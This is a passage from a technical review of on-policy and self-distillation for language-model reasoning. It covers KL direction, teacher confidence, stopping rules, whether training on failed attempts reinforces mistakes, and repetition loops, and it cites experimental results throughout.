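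The teacher's next-token probabilities can become less informative as the student's attempt goes on. Liu, Lou and colleagues measured the teacher's *confidence* (the probability of its most likely next token). Both confidence and accuracy fell as the student's text got longer, but confidence stayed much higher on the teacher's own text.

In the extreme case, the teacher would give every token the same probability. Suppose the student gives the only two possible tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while the teacher gives each 0.5. The token log-ratios are −0.59 and +1.61, so training makes the student less sure of its choice. Liu, Lou and colleagues write that the remaining signal would strengthen the student's existing habits, but under reverse KL it weakens them. Either way, the student learns nothing about which token is correct.

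At positions where the student is unsure, a proposed remedy called *lookahead group reward* takes the student's eight most likely tokens and measures how confident the teacher would be about the next token after each. A token earns a bonus if it leaves the teacher more confident than the other candidates do. With a 7-billion-parameter student, the average score over five mathematics tests and one coding test rose from 45.8 with ordinary distillation to 48.4.

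The bonus lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter student's scores on all three AIME tests when the student could write at most 3,000 tokens in training, but raised them by 2.9 to 4.9 points when the limit was 39,000. One would expect this pattern if the teacher's feedback weakens late in long attempts. However, each AIME test has only 30 problems, so five points is about one and a half problems.

High teacher confidence doesn't mean the attempt is correct, however. In the crate problem, the teacher gives "60" a 99% probability after "4 × 15 =", although the attempt has already gone wrong. It would probably be less confident about the next word after "Wait", because a correction can begin in many ways, so the bonus could discourage corrections. When Liu, Lou and colleagues made the bonus ten times larger, accuracy fell and the student tended to repeat itself, which raised the teacher's confidence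 without solving the problem. *Mismatch Matters* describes a related problem in ordinary distillation, where a student's repetition can reinforce itself if the teacher also continues the loop.

### Two peaks after a mistake

The teacher can still offer useful feedback when its confidence is low. Jiang and colleagues argue that after a mistake, the teacher's probabilities can have two peaks, one on continuing the flawed text and the other on a word such as "Wait" that begins a correction. How much the student learns from the second peak depends on the direction of the KL divergence.

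Suppose that after "Each crate holds 15 bottles." the teacher assigns a 40% probability to "Wait" and a 60% probability to carrying on. The table shows the first push on "Wait" when the loss compares all the probabilities. The push for reverse KL is calculated as in the earlier examples, and the push for forward KL is the teacher's probability minus the student's.

| Student's probability of "Wait" | Push under reverse KL | Push under forward KL |
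|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.161 | +0.300 |
| 2% | +0.068 | +0.380 |
| 0.1% | +0.006 | +0.399 |

Under reverse KL, a student that almost never corrects itself gets almost no training signal to start doing so. Most of the loss comes from text that continues without a correction, because the student assigns most of its probability to that text.

Forward KL gives the correction much more weight, but Jiang and colleagues warn that it pushes the student towards text it would rarely write, which can make training unstable. In an experiment by Liu, Lou and colleagues, forward-KL training broke down after about 50 steps, and accuracy on AIME 2024 fell towards zero. Training did not collapse in Jiang and colleagues' own experiments. Across five mathematics tests, a 1.7-billion-parameter student averaged 25.3 with forward KL and 26.2 with a version of reverse KL, and a 4-billion-parameter student averaged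 35.8 with both. The direction of the KL therefore made little difference in these tests, even though it can change the push on a rare correction by a factor of 60.

Jiang and colleagues derive the two peaks from an argument about what a good teacher should do, but an experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that real teachers sometimes favour a correction. The experiment covered 40 failed attempts at problems the teacher could solve. At about 390 positions, or roughly ten per attempt, the teacher's first choice was a word such as "wait", "but" or "however" and the student's was something else. Some of these words also have ordinary uses, so not all of them would have begun a correction.

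### Why a fixed attempt teaches only the first word

Even a strong push on "Wait" runs into the problem described earlier, that the student's text doesn't change while the teacher scores it. Jiang and colleagues compare the lessons the student would need with those that a fixed attempt can provide. In the crate problem, with each word treated as one token, they might look like this:

| Lesson | What recovery requires | What the fixed attempt provides |
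|---|---|---|
| 1 | After "…holds 15 bottles.", write "Wait" | After "…holds 15 bottles.", write "Wait" |
| 2 | After "…15 bottles. Wait", write "the" | After "…15 bottles. 4", write "Wait" |
| 3 | After "…15 bottles. Wait the", write "problem" | After "…15 bottles. 4 ×", write "Wait" |

Only the first lesson on the left also appears in the attempt. Giving some tokens more weight in the loss can't add the missing lessons, so Jiang and colleagues have the teacher rewrite the attempt before distillation.

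This limits what the student can learn from one attempt, but training uses many. If the student writes "Wait" in two attempts out of a hundred, the teacher scores the words that follow it in those two. As the student learns to write "Wait" more often, it gets more feedback on how to continue. If the probability of writing "Wait" starts at 0.1% and training uses reverse KL, that process may hardly begin.

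Some evidence suggests that students can learn when to start a correction. *OPD-Aha* (2026) used a modified teacher signal to train models on questions about images. At first, the student became more likely to write reflective words everywhere. Later in training, this increase faded at most positions but remained strong just before the places where a reflection belonged. In the same experiments, the teacher's wrong preferences were harder to reverse late in an attempt.

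A student that writes "Wait" at the right point must still be able to finish the correction. Li and colleagues tested this by inserting the teacher's reflective word into a failed attempt and letting the student, Qwen3-1.7B, continue alone. Its success rate was on average 6.6 percentage points higher than when it continued from the same place without help. When they gave each problem equal weight, the gain was 5.1 points and could have been due to chance.

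They also inserted reflective words throughout the student's attempts at 200 other problems. The student's own use of such words rose from 2.5 to 8.4 per attempt, and its attempts became 60% longer. It solved 34.9% of the problems, compared with 32.9% after a similar number of replacements at random points, a difference that could also be due to chance. The reflective words in its context led the student to express more doubt, but didn't clearly make it better at resolving that doubt.

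*Teacher Should Think Ahead* (2026) found that a teacher becomes less uncertain as it continues from a student's prefix. At the first token, its probability may be split between options such as correcting the student's mistake and continuing with it, but once it has chosen one, the following words are easier for it to predict. Distillation that scores only the student's tokens leaves out those words, so a longer teacher continuation could provide guidance that the student otherwise misses.

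### Stopping when the scores lose contrast

If late scores contain little information, it may be better to ignore them. In *Prefix Teach, Suffix Fade*, Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) studied a Qwen3-1.7B student with a 30-billion-parameter teacher. Late in the distilled student's attempts, the average token log-ratio was about −0.3, so the two models' predictions still differed. But the scores varied much less from token to token than they had near the start. They can't have been completely flat, because if every possible next token had the same score, that score would have to be zero, but they had become less useful for telling good tokens from bad ones.

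The researchers turned this into a rule for stopping. At each position, they take the student's four most likely tokens and measure the gap between the two that the teacher ranks highest. They average the gap over each sentence and use a statistical test to find a point after which the averages are clearly lower. The test penalises the extra complexity of assuming a drop, so they keep the whole attempt if the evidence for one is weak. Otherwise, they train only on the tokens before the drop and increase the weight of those tokens to compensate.

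| Supervision | Average on five mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| None (the original student) | 24.9% |
| Whole attempt | 36.8% |
| Stopping points shuffled between attempts | 38.0% |
| Same cut-off for every attempt, 1,024 to 8,192 tokens | 38.6% to 39.4% |
| Up to the detected drop | 40.1% |

The rule improved on full supervision by 3.3 points, but a fixed cut-off at 4,096 tokens already gave 2.6 of them. Most of the benefit therefore came from stopping early, and the teacher's contrast helped choose a somewhat better place to stop. The rule's median stopping point was only 13% of the way through an attempt. At that point, the reweighting makes each score that is kept count nearly eight times as much, which may account for part of the gain. The rule also improved the results of students with 4 and 8 billion parameters, by 2.3 and 2.1 points respectively.

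The size of the gap doesn't show whether the student has made a mistake. A small gap may only mean that two wordings are equally good, and the gap can be large even after a mistake. With the probabilities used above, a teacher that gives "Wait" 40% and carrying on 60% has a gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, if carrying on means a single token. When the same teacher later predicts "60" with 99% confidence, the gap is at least ln(0.99/0.01), or 4.6. At these two positions, the rule would rate the useful hint as less worth teaching than the arithmetic that follows from the mistake. Averaging over sentences reduces the effect of any single position, but the rule still doesn't distinguish a choice between wordings from a choice between questioning a mistake and continuing from it.

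Feedback late in an answer can still help. In *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter student, which had no previous instruction training, on only part of each attempt. The student started at 5.2% accuracy on AIME 2024. After 30 steps, it reached 34.8% when trained on the first 1,024 tokens and 23.8% when trained on the last 1,024. Some of the gain from the late tokens may have come from learning how to finish and present an answer.

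Supervising the whole attempt gave the best result after 30 steps, at 40.0%. After 60 steps, full supervision was about as good as a schedule that began with very short prefixes and gradually lengthened them, but the schedule needed less than half the computation. So late supervision did no visible harm in this experiment, whereas in the one by Liu, Zhuang and colleagues, every fixed cut-off beat full supervision. The two experiments used different students, teachers and training problems, and neither separated late tokens in correct attempts from those in failed ones.

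### How much help the student needs

Even if a teacher can recover from a flawed answer, it may be of little use to a student that can't follow it. Li and colleagues measured this by varying how much the teacher wrote before the student took over again. They intervened in 40 failed attempts, at nearly 6,000 positions where the two models preferred different tokens, and compared the results with the student continuing alone from the same position.

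| Teacher writes | Average gain in success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | +1.41 points | 0.66 to 2.15 |
| 16 tokens | +3.25 points | 2.15 to 4.36 |
| 128 tokens | +16.51 points | 12.82 to 20.20 |
| The rest of the answer | +79.68 points | 74.25 to 85.10 |

The last row shows that the teacher can usually still reach a correct answer from late in a student's failed attempt. It finished correctly from 75% of the positions in the last fifth of an attempt, compared with 94% in the first fifth. The student's success rate when continuing alone fell from 16% in the first fifth to 5% in the last.

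Those results are much better than the 29% from the experiment with the eight cuts, although the teacher was the same and the student was the same model before distillation. The main reason is probably that Li and colleagues used only ten problems, which the teacher always solved and the student never did. This makes the value of the teacher's help easy to see, but it also makes a full takeover look better than it would on typical problems. The student in the eight-cut experiment had also been through 80 steps of distillation, which may have made its prefixes harder to rescue, as in the tests by Liu, Lou and colleagues.

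The first row suggests that the teacher usually can't rescue an attempt by changing one token. After the correction, the student still has to write the rest and can repeat the old mistake or make a new one. However, a few tokens could still be decisive, even with such a small average gain. Each attempt had about 148 of these positions. If changing a token at just three of them raised the success rate by 70 points and the others had no effect, the average gain would be 1.42 points, almost exactly what Li and colleagues measured. They couldn't reliably identify such positions in advance. A predictor that combined 13 features, including the size of the disagreement, was only slightly better than chance at picking out the replacements that helped.

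The experiment with repeated replacements is more informative because it used 200 randomly chosen problems instead of the ten selected ones. When the software chose positions by the size of the disagreement, about three replacements per attempt raised accuracy from 28.4% to 35.1%. Accuracy reached 54.3% with 24 replacements and 71.1% with 152, close to the 74.5% from replacing tokens at nearly all disagreements. If one token usually decided an attempt and stood out as a large disagreement, the first few replacements should have produced most of the gain.

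Li and colleagues also checked whether the teacher was simply supplying the answer near the end, by stopping the replacements a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through and letting the student finish alone. Each replacement raised accuracy by about 0.1 percentage points wherever they stopped, so the early corrections still helped after the teacher stepped back. But on the few problems that the student sometimes solved and the teacher never did, frequent replacements reduced the student's accuracy from 31% to 19%, although this result is based on only 16 attempts.

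Distillation has to put the same help into the student's parameters, and it only partly succeeded. After 256 training steps, the student's accuracy rose from 27.1% to 48.8%. On its old attempts, the student now agreed with the teacher's first choice at 35.5% of the positions where they had differed.

The student learned least at the positions where a correction helped most. At these positions, the teacher's preferred token wasn't among the student's sixteen most likely tokens. Inserting the teacher's token there raised the success rate by 5.3 points, nearly four times the overall average gain. But the loss compared the models only on the student's sixteen tokens, so it didn't directly encourage the teacher's token. The student came to agree with the teacher at only 14.6% of these positions, compared with 37.0% of the others.

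Distillation therefore leaves much of the teacher's help unused. A smaller student, with 0.6 billion parameters, solved 27.9% of the problems after distillation from the same teacher and 58.8% with about 105 of the teacher's tokens inserted into each attempt.

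## Does training on failed attempts teach the mistake?

A teacher that misses a mistake may simply leave it uncorrected, but in the strong form of laundering, training makes the mistake, or the text that follows from it, more likely. In an experiment from October 2026, distillation on problems a student often failed didn't improve the student and usually made it worse. Other students improved a lot after training on problems that even their teachers failed. None of these experiments measured whether the mistakes themselves became more likely.

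### Training on problems the student often fails

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting or Continuing?*, started with 8,000 competition problems and kept the 1,034 that the student, Qwen3-1.7B, solved at most 75% of the time. They trained the student on 904 of these, with Qwen3-4B as the teacher. Some runs updated all of the student's parameters, while others left them unchanged and trained a small add-on to steer the student. One such add-on was a *soft prefix*, a set of learned vectors placed before the problem.

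The KL between the two models fell during training, but accuracy on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 never rose.

| Configuration | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Problems gained / lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft prefix, loss modelled on self-distillation | 26.7% | 13.3% | 2 / 6 |
| Soft prefix, ordinary distillation | 26.7% | 20.0% | 0 / 2 |
| All parameters, forward KL | 40.0% | 30.0% | 2 / 5 |
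| All parameters, reverse KL | 46.7% | 36.7% | 2 / 5 |
| Standard trainer, reverse KL, seed 42 | 46.7% | 40.0% | 3 / 5 |
| The same, seed 0 | 40.0% | 20.0% | 0 / 6 |
| The same, seed 1 | 40.0% | 40.0% | 3 / 3 |

The researchers count the first five rows as separate configurations and the last two as repeats. Three more configurations, from a second set of experiments, also got worse. If each of the eight had an even chance of going up or down, the probability of all eight moving in the same direction would be 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 0.0078.

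That calculation overstates the evidence. The configurations all start from the same student and mostly use the same 30 test problems, so they aren't independent. One of the eight used reinforcement learning with no teacher, and another imitated reference solutions. Without those two, the probability is 0.031 even if the other six were independent. Accuracy also fell in the run without a teacher, which suggests that something other than teacher scores can lower it here. But that was a single run, and it trained only an add-on. No run used reinforcement learning to update the student itself on these problems.

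The individual results are also noisy. Each problem counts for 3.3 points, and the original student scored between 40.0% and 46.7% in repeated evaluations. Training the same configuration with three different seeds changed accuracy by −6.7, −20.0 and 0.0 points. The researchers also tested two of the fully trained students on AIME 2025, and each solved one more problem than the original student.

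To check their code for faults, the researchers used the same trainer on an easier task. With a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher, Qwen2.5-0.5B improved from 43.6% to 48.2% on 1,319 grade-school math problems (the 95% interval for the gain was 2.0 to 7.4 points). They conclude that distillation works when most of the training text is correct, but can reinforce errors when most of it comes from failed attempts.

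But the smaller student failed more than half of its test problems, and probably a similar share of its training problems, and distillation still helped it. Qwen3-1.7B also solved its hard problems some of the time. In a sample of 800 candidate problems, it didn't always solve 116, and about 28% of its attempts at those succeeded. The subset leaves out the easiest of the 116, so the model's success rate on it was somewhat lower. The two experiments also differ in models, problems and difficulty, so the share of failed attempts may not explain the difference between them.

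A falling KL combined with falling accuracy also doesn't show that the student learned its own mistakes, because the same pattern would appear if training had damaged some unrelated ability. Each update in the table's runs used between one and four attempts, and 200 to 500 of these updates could move an already capable student in a partly random direction. These settings can't be the whole explanation, because the successful run on easier problems also used only eight attempts per update, with a higher learning rate than the runs that trained all parameters, although its student had less ability to lose.

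### Training on problems the teacher fails

In *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters if the teacher can solve the training problems. For each of two students, they picked two teachers and built two sets of 7,000 problems, one that both teachers solved and one that both failed. One teacher in each pair was trained with the same recipe as the student, and the other had additional reinforcement learning on mathematics. The table gives the change in the student's average score over six competition tests.

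| Student | Teacher | Trained on problems both teachers failed | Trained on problems both teachers solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | JustRL-1.5B (extra reinforcement learning) | +6.1 | +4.4 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | R1-Distill-7B (same recipe) | 0.0 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B-RL-Math (extra reinforcement learning) | +13.7 | +13.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B (same recipe) | +1.2 | +0.2 |

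The results depended heavily on the choice of teacher but hardly at all on whether the teacher could solve the problems. This is strong evidence against the idea that a teacher without the answer mostly passes on its errors. It is weaker evidence about the student's own failures, because the researchers sorted problems by whether the teachers solved them. The student presumably failed most of the problems that two stronger models had failed, but the paper doesn't report how often. The researchers also counted a problem as failed after a teacher's single wrong attempt, so the teacher could have solved some of these problems on another try.

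A second experiment suggests how a teacher can help even when the teacher can't produce the correct answer. The researchers built an artificial teacher by flattening or sharpening the student's own next-token probabilities until their entropy, a measure of uncertainty, matched JustRL-1.5B's at each position. The artificial teacher still ranked the possible tokens exactly as the student did.

In the crate problem, suppose the student gives "15" a probability of 0.9 and "12" only 0.1, while the better teacher gives "12" 0.6 and "15" 0.4. The artificial teacher assigns the better teacher's probabilities in the student's order, so it gives "15" 0.6 and "12" 0.4. It still ranks the mistaken "15" first, but the log-ratio for "15" is ln(0.6/0.9), or −0.41, so training makes the student less confident in it. After 100 training steps, R1-Distill-1.5B had gained 2.2 points from this artificial teacher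 and 4.8 from the real JustRL-1.5B. A teacher that never ranked a different token first thus produced nearly half the gain. A student could learn to lower its confidence in this way from a failed attempt as well as from a successful one.

### When the teacher rewards a wrong answer

Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?*, counted how often the teacher's scores contradict the outcome check. For each of 500 problems, they sampled one correct and one wrong attempt from Qwen3-1.7B with its thinking mode off. They called an attempt *noisy* if the teacher scored a wrong final answer above zero or a correct one below zero.

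With a 4-billion-parameter teacher, 40.8% of the wrong answers got a positive score and 20.4% of the correct ones got a negative score. A 235-billion-parameter teacher gave negative scores to 97.8% of the correct answers and 96.6% of the wrong ones, so its scores hardly distinguished between them.

The 40.8% covers only the final answer, so it isn't direct evidence for the strong form. In the crate problem, the teacher may well reward "55" after "60 − 5 =", because the subtraction is correct. The teacher's feedback where the mistake began matters more, and Ding and Zhang didn't measure it.

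They did test whether such attempts do harm. One student trained on all attempts, another only on noisy ones, and a third only on the rest. All three reached similar accuracy on AIME 2024 after a similar number of steps. In the balanced sample of 500 problems, two thirds of the noisy attempts were wrong attempts whose answers the teacher had rewarded. If the strong form were a large effect, training mostly on such failures should have held the student back, though a test with 30 problems could easily miss a small effect. Leaving out failed attempts also made no clear difference in Ma's training runs.

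Ding and Zhang suspect that little of this improvement comes from the teacher's judgement. They removed all the teacher's scores and instead gave a fixed score of −0.5 to the 20% of tokens the student had rated least probable. The student improved about as much as it did with distillation. When they used a fixed score of +0.2 instead, its answers shrank to almost nothing within 40 steps. Suppressing unlikely tokens may account for much of the improvement, and it works in both failed and successful attempts.

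However, this student had an unusually easy way to improve. It scored 13.4% on AIME 2024 with thinking mode off, while the same model scored 46.6% with thinking mode on. During training with the fixed negative score, its answers grew to about 12,000 tokens. Training may have been restoring the kind of reasoning it could already do with thinking mode on. If so, almost any training that encouraged longer reasoning would help, and a few badly scored tokens wouldn't matter much.

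### Comparing the teacher's push with the best possible one

Armandpour and colleagues avoid this problem by examining the update itself. If the student gives token $j$ a probability $p_j$ and reaches a correct answer with probability $s_j$ after writing it, the update that most improves success at that position pushes on the token by

$$p_j\,(s_j - \bar{s}), \qquad \bar{s} = \sum_k p_k s_k$$

The *gradient alignment score* is the cosine between this ideal push and the push from distillation.

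The researchers sampled 200 attempts per question and examined two correct and two wrong ones. They then generated 45,000 to 200,000 further completions per question to estimate the success rates. They did this for eight teachers. Three were larger models, and five were the student itself with example solutions in its prompt.

The average scores were slightly positive, and higher on failed attempts than on successful ones, which is evidence against a general tendency to reinforce failure. Giving more weight to positions where the choice of token mattered more for success raised the averages to 0.093–0.118 on failed attempts and 0.010–0.046 on successful ones. Four case studies on AIME 2025 problems, with attempts of 5,000 to 30,000 tokens, showed a similar pattern.

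But the scores varied widely between positions, with a standard deviation of 0.83 to 0.91. This is partly because, when only two tokens are involved, each update can only move probability from one to the other, so the score is essentially +1 or −1. If every position were like this, the smaller student's average of 0.044 on failed BoolQ attempts would mean that the teacher pushed the right way at about 52% of positions and the wrong way at 48%. In the full data, 51% to 52% of positions had a positive score, so the teacher's feedback on failed attempts helped on average but was only slightly more likely to help than to hurt at any one position.

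The method also can't measure the positions that would test the laundering argument. If the student can't recover from "15", every next token has a success rate of zero, so each $s_j$ equals the average and the ideal push is zero on every token. The cosine with a zero vector is undefined, so Armandpour and colleagues exclude such positions, along with all questions that the student never solved.

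Rare recoveries can disappear in the same way. If "Wait" leads to a correct answer 1% of the time, there is a 37% chance that 100 completions will all fail, and an 82% chance that 20 will. When they all fail, the position looks hopeless and drops out of the average. The positive scores on failed attempts therefore come mostly from places where the student could still succeed, including many before the mistake.

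A zero push means that no change at that position would directly help or hurt this attempt. Training there can still affect the student at other positions, because all positions share the same parameters. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) measured these side effects in *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers*. The sampled token's probability almost always moved in the direction of its score when they updated the student on a single position, but only about half of the time when they updated it on many positions together, as in real training. The sign of the score on a flawed continuation is therefore only weak evidence of whether training made that continuation more likely.

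### Repetition loops

The clearest known cases of a teacher giving bad text high probabilities are repetition loops. In an example from Fu and colleagues, the student had effectively reached an answer but kept writing, and the teacher still gave high probabilities to filler words such as "implies". Later the student kept repeating "wait", and the teacher sometimes gave the repetition a higher probability than the student did. The text eventually broke down into malformed sentences, partly in Chinese, and the teacher still gave many of those tokens high probabilities.

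Zhang, Liao and colleagues call this *spurious agreement* and trace one instance to its cause. Their student, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, ended its answers with one special marker, and the teacher, Qwen3-8B, used a different one. The teacher's scores heavily penalised the student's marker, so the student stopped writing it. But the student almost never wrote the teacher's marker, so training on sampled tokens gave it almost no chance to learn that marker. Having lost its usual way to stop, the student produced longer and more repetitive answers.

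The researchers tested this explanation in two runs. In one, they treated the two markers as the same token. In the other, they kept the markers different but removed the update wherever the student wrote one of them.

| | Original | Markers treated as the same | No update on end markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that hit the length limit | 95% | 25% | 25% |
| Average answer length on test problems (tokens) | 7,234 | 3,939 | 3,761 |
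| Teacher's probability on tokens in both models' top 16 | 98.8% | 98.9% | about 99% |

Either change prevented the collapse. The last row is almost identical in all three runs, so high agreement doesn't show whether the student is writing sensible answers or looping. When the researchers had the teacher continue the student's text, it rarely looped from the original prompt but looped more often from text that was already repetitive, and it could no longer guide the student out of the repetition.

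This is a small example of the strong form, in which the teacher accepts bad text and the student produces more and more of it. But it began with a mismatch between two markers, and a mathematical mistake may not behave the same way. Zhang, Liao and colleagues also attached a large artificial penalty to ordinary tokens such as "So", one at a time. The student stopped using the penalized token and wrote something else that the teacher accepted, with only a slight loss of accuracy. It had no such substitute for an end marker, which it needed to finish an answer.

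Loops are also easier to predict than reasoning errors. After a phrase has appeared five times, a sixth appearance is likely regardless of the problem, so even an excellent teacher may give it a high probability. The probability a teacher gives to a misread number depends on how well it can solve the problem.

### Why the results may differ

The choice of teacher probably explains much of the student's failure to gain in the hard-subset experiment. The two models came from the same family and were trained with a similar recipe. Yang, Tang and colleagues also distilled Qwen3-4B into Qwen3-1.7B with thinking mode off, without restricting training to problems the student failed, and the gain was only 0.5 points. If this pair gains almost nothing from ordinary problems, laundering isn't needed to explain why it fails to gain from hard ones. A decline would still need an explanation, but most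 of the measured declines are within the noise.

The student's strength matters too. The hard-subset experiment left thinking mode on, so the student already reasoned at length and couldn't make the easy gain available to Ding and Zhang's student. This can't be the only difference, because R1-Distill-1.5B also reasons at length and still gained up to 11.0 points from a teacher with additional reinforcement learning.

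A teacher can also be too different from the student. Rui Wang, Hongru Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation: Roles, Pathologies, and Regulations*, compared the average token log-ratio on correct and wrong attempts:

$$\text{informativeness} = \mathbb{E}[\bar{r} \mid \text{correct}] - \mathbb{E}[\bar{r} \mid \text{wrong}]$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the average log-ratio over an attempt. The measure is negative when the teacher's scores favour wrong attempts over correct ones, as we would expect if the strong form were common. Of four teachers for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the most capable had a persistently negative value, and its student stayed near 2% on AIME 2025. For a smaller teacher, also trained by reinforcement learning, the value started below zero but rose above it, and that teacher produced the best student. Four runs can't establish a rule, and differences in style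 or length could also make the value negative. But the measure takes little compute, and a laboratory can use it as an early warning.

The reason a student fails a problem may matter as much as how often it fails. In the synthetic experiments of *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026), students learned a new procedure from a teacher and carried it out correctly in more than 95% of attempts. When the answer depended on facts they didn't know, their accuracy never rose much above 30%. The teacher was confident of the right digits, but the student couldn't distinguish between the candidates, and the KL divergence levelled off above zero. Selecting problems that the student fails probably increases the share that depend on missing knowledge. In the hard-subset experiment's sample of 800 problems, even including a full worked solution in the prompt raised accuracy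 on the never-solved problems only from zero to 17.5%.

These training experiments don't account for position within the attempt. A failed attempt usually begins with sound text, where the teacher's feedback is as useful as in any other attempt. Then comes the mistake, which the teacher may or may not penalise, followed by text that may or may not be recoverable. A student could learn good habits from the sound text and a bad one from the rest, and its test score would show only the net effect. The length of the attempt can change this net effect. If the loss averages over all tokens in an attempt, the correction for a mistake becomes weaker the longer the student continues from it. For example, a score of −1.386 on "15" contributes −0.014 in an attempt of 100 tokens but only −0.0014 in one of 1,000.

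On balance, the evidence doesn't support the claim that distilling on failed attempts generally teaches mistakes, and some methods deliberately train only on those attempts. The evidence doesn't settle whether particular mistakes, such as misreadings that the student and teacher share, become more likely while overall accuracy rises.

### The experiment that would decide it

A direct test would compare the student on the same failed attempts before and after training. Researchers would collect these attempts from the untrained student and mark the first mistake in each. They would take two prefixes from each attempt, one ending just before the mistake and one ending just after it. After training, they would give the same prefixes to the trained student.

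| Measurement | If training corrects the mistake | Weak form | Strong form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the mistake, from the cut before it | Falls | Stays about the same | Rises |
| Probability of starting a correction, from the cut after it | Rises | Stays about the same | Falls |
| Correct answers when the student continues after the mistake | More | About the same | Fewer |

The strong form would hold if training made either the mistake more likely or the correction less likely. The probability of the whole flawed continuation would be misleading by itself, because it can rise when the student gets better at arithmetic. "60" becomes more likely after "4 × 15 =", and so does the rest of the failed solution. The test should therefore focus on the places where the student could correct the mistake. It should also include correct prefixes of similar length, to distinguish a student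 that has learned to notice mistakes from one that has learned to write "Wait" everywhere.

To find the cause of any change, several copies of the student would train for the same number of updates:

- on failed attempts, with all the teacher's scores;
- on failed attempts, without the scores after the mistake;
- on successful attempts;
- on the same problems by reinforcement learning from an outcome check, with no teacher.

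A difference between the first two copies would show what the text after the mistake contributes. The last copy is the control that the hard-subset experiment lacked. Some prefixes should come from problems that no copy trained on, to test whether any change carries over to them.

The test is feasible but would need far more than 30 problems. An 80% chance of detecting a drop in the recovery rate from 10% to 7% requires about 1,350 independent continuations before training and as many after it. Continuations from the same prefix aren't independent, so a few hundred prefixes with 16 continuations each would be a sensible start. The probabilities of particular tokens need no sampling, because the model computes them exactly.

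Zhang, Liao and colleagues have already made a similar measurement. They compared a student's forward KL from its teacher on fixed prefixes before and after distillation. For a poorly matched student and teacher, it rose at some positions where the student had been confident and far from the teacher. Training had moved the student further away at those positions, which the loss on fresh attempts wouldn't have revealed. But the teacher wrote all the prefixes, so the results don't cover what happens after a student's own mistake.

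## When the teacher is the same model with the solution in view

A teacher that has to solve the problem on its own may misread it the same way the student did. In self-distillation, the teacher's prompt contains a worked solution, which should expose such a mistake. Experiments from 2026 suggest that the solution makes the teacher much better at finishing a flawed attempt correctly, but that the teacher's token scores rarely single out where the attempt went wrong.

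### One model, two prompts

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, describe the basic procedure. For the crate problem, it works like this:

1. The student's prompt contains only the problem, and the student writes one attempt.
2. The teacher is a copy of the same model. Its prompt contains the problem, the reference solution and an instruction to solve the problem using its own approach.
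3. The software puts the student's attempt where the teacher's answer would go, and the teacher scores it as in ordinary on-policy distillation.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities, computed without the solution, closer to the teacher's.

If the teacher and student shared trainable parameters, training could also close the gap by making the teacher ignore the solution. A *stop-gradient* prevents this by treating the teacher's probabilities as constants. Zhao and colleagues also freeze the teacher at its starting parameters.

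In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) replace the reference solution with feedback. Their teacher's prompt contains an error message from running the student's program, or one of the student's successful attempts at the same problem. They also apply a stop-gradient, but let the teacher's parameters slowly follow the student's. Song and Zheng describe a third version, by Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), that uses demonstrations. According to *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026), that version does much worse when the teacher's prompt contains only the final answer.

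Zhao and colleagues report these averages over three mathematics competitions:

| Student | Before training | Reinforcement learning, best checkpoint | Self-distillation, after 100 steps | Self-distillation, best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.1 | 37.7 | 42.5 | 43.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.2 | 62.7 | 61.4 | 63.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.8 | 64.0 | 63.4 | 64.8 |

Choosing the best checkpoint by its test score inflates the results of both methods. At a fixed 100 steps, only the smallest student had improved much. But self-distillation required much less generated text, with one attempt of up to 1,024 tokens per problem, compared with eight attempts of up to 16,000 tokens each for reinforcement learning.

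Hübotter and colleagues report larger advantages over reinforcement learning, with scores of 48.8% against 41.2% on the programming test LiveCodeBench v6 and 70.2% against 66.6% on science questions and tool use. But *CEPO* (2026) reports that both methods left the student below its starting score on four of five benchmarks.

A gain also doesn't prove that the student learned from the solution. In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) trained students with thinking mode off under teachers with thinking mode on, and varied only whether the teacher's prompt included the solution. In tests with thinking mode off, students whose teachers lacked the solution scored 1.4, 15.2 and 8.6 points higher at the three model sizes, although the first difference could be due to chance. In tests with thinking mode on, the differences were small and mixed.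 Much of the benefit with thinking mode off therefore seems to come from the teacher's thinking mode.

### Why the solution might expose a mistake

Suppose the student gives the wrong answer "15" a probability of 0.4 and the correct answer "12" a probability of 0.6. A copy of the model without the solution would assign the same probabilities, so it would not penalize "15". But a copy whose prompt includes "4 × 12 = 48" might give "15" a probability of only 0.05. The log-ratio would then be ln(0.05/0.4), or about −2.08, which is a clear penalty at the point where the student made the mistake.

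In some published examples, the scores are concentrated on the tokens related to the mistake. In one from Hübotter and colleagues, the student wrote a function that returned the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback was "Don't include n." The log-ratios were close to zero except around the code that set the end of the range. *Self-Distillation Zero* shows a similar pattern for a failed attempt, where the teacher's prompt stated that the attempt was wrong. These are single examples, and in both the teacher had extra information about the attempt itself. A teacher given a reference solution has to find the discrepancy by comparing the solution with the attempt.

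Capping the loss could also cancel a good correction. Zhao and colleagues cap each token's term in the forward KL because stylistic words contributed more to the loss than mathematical ones. A term above the cap no longer affects the update. In the example above, the term for "12" is 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.6), or 0.44, well over the cap of 0.05 that Qiu and Agarwal use in their version. Only the term for "15" still affects the update, and that term falls as the student gives "15" *more* probability. The push on "15" would be −0.35 without the cap but is +0.03 with it, which slightly favours the mistake.

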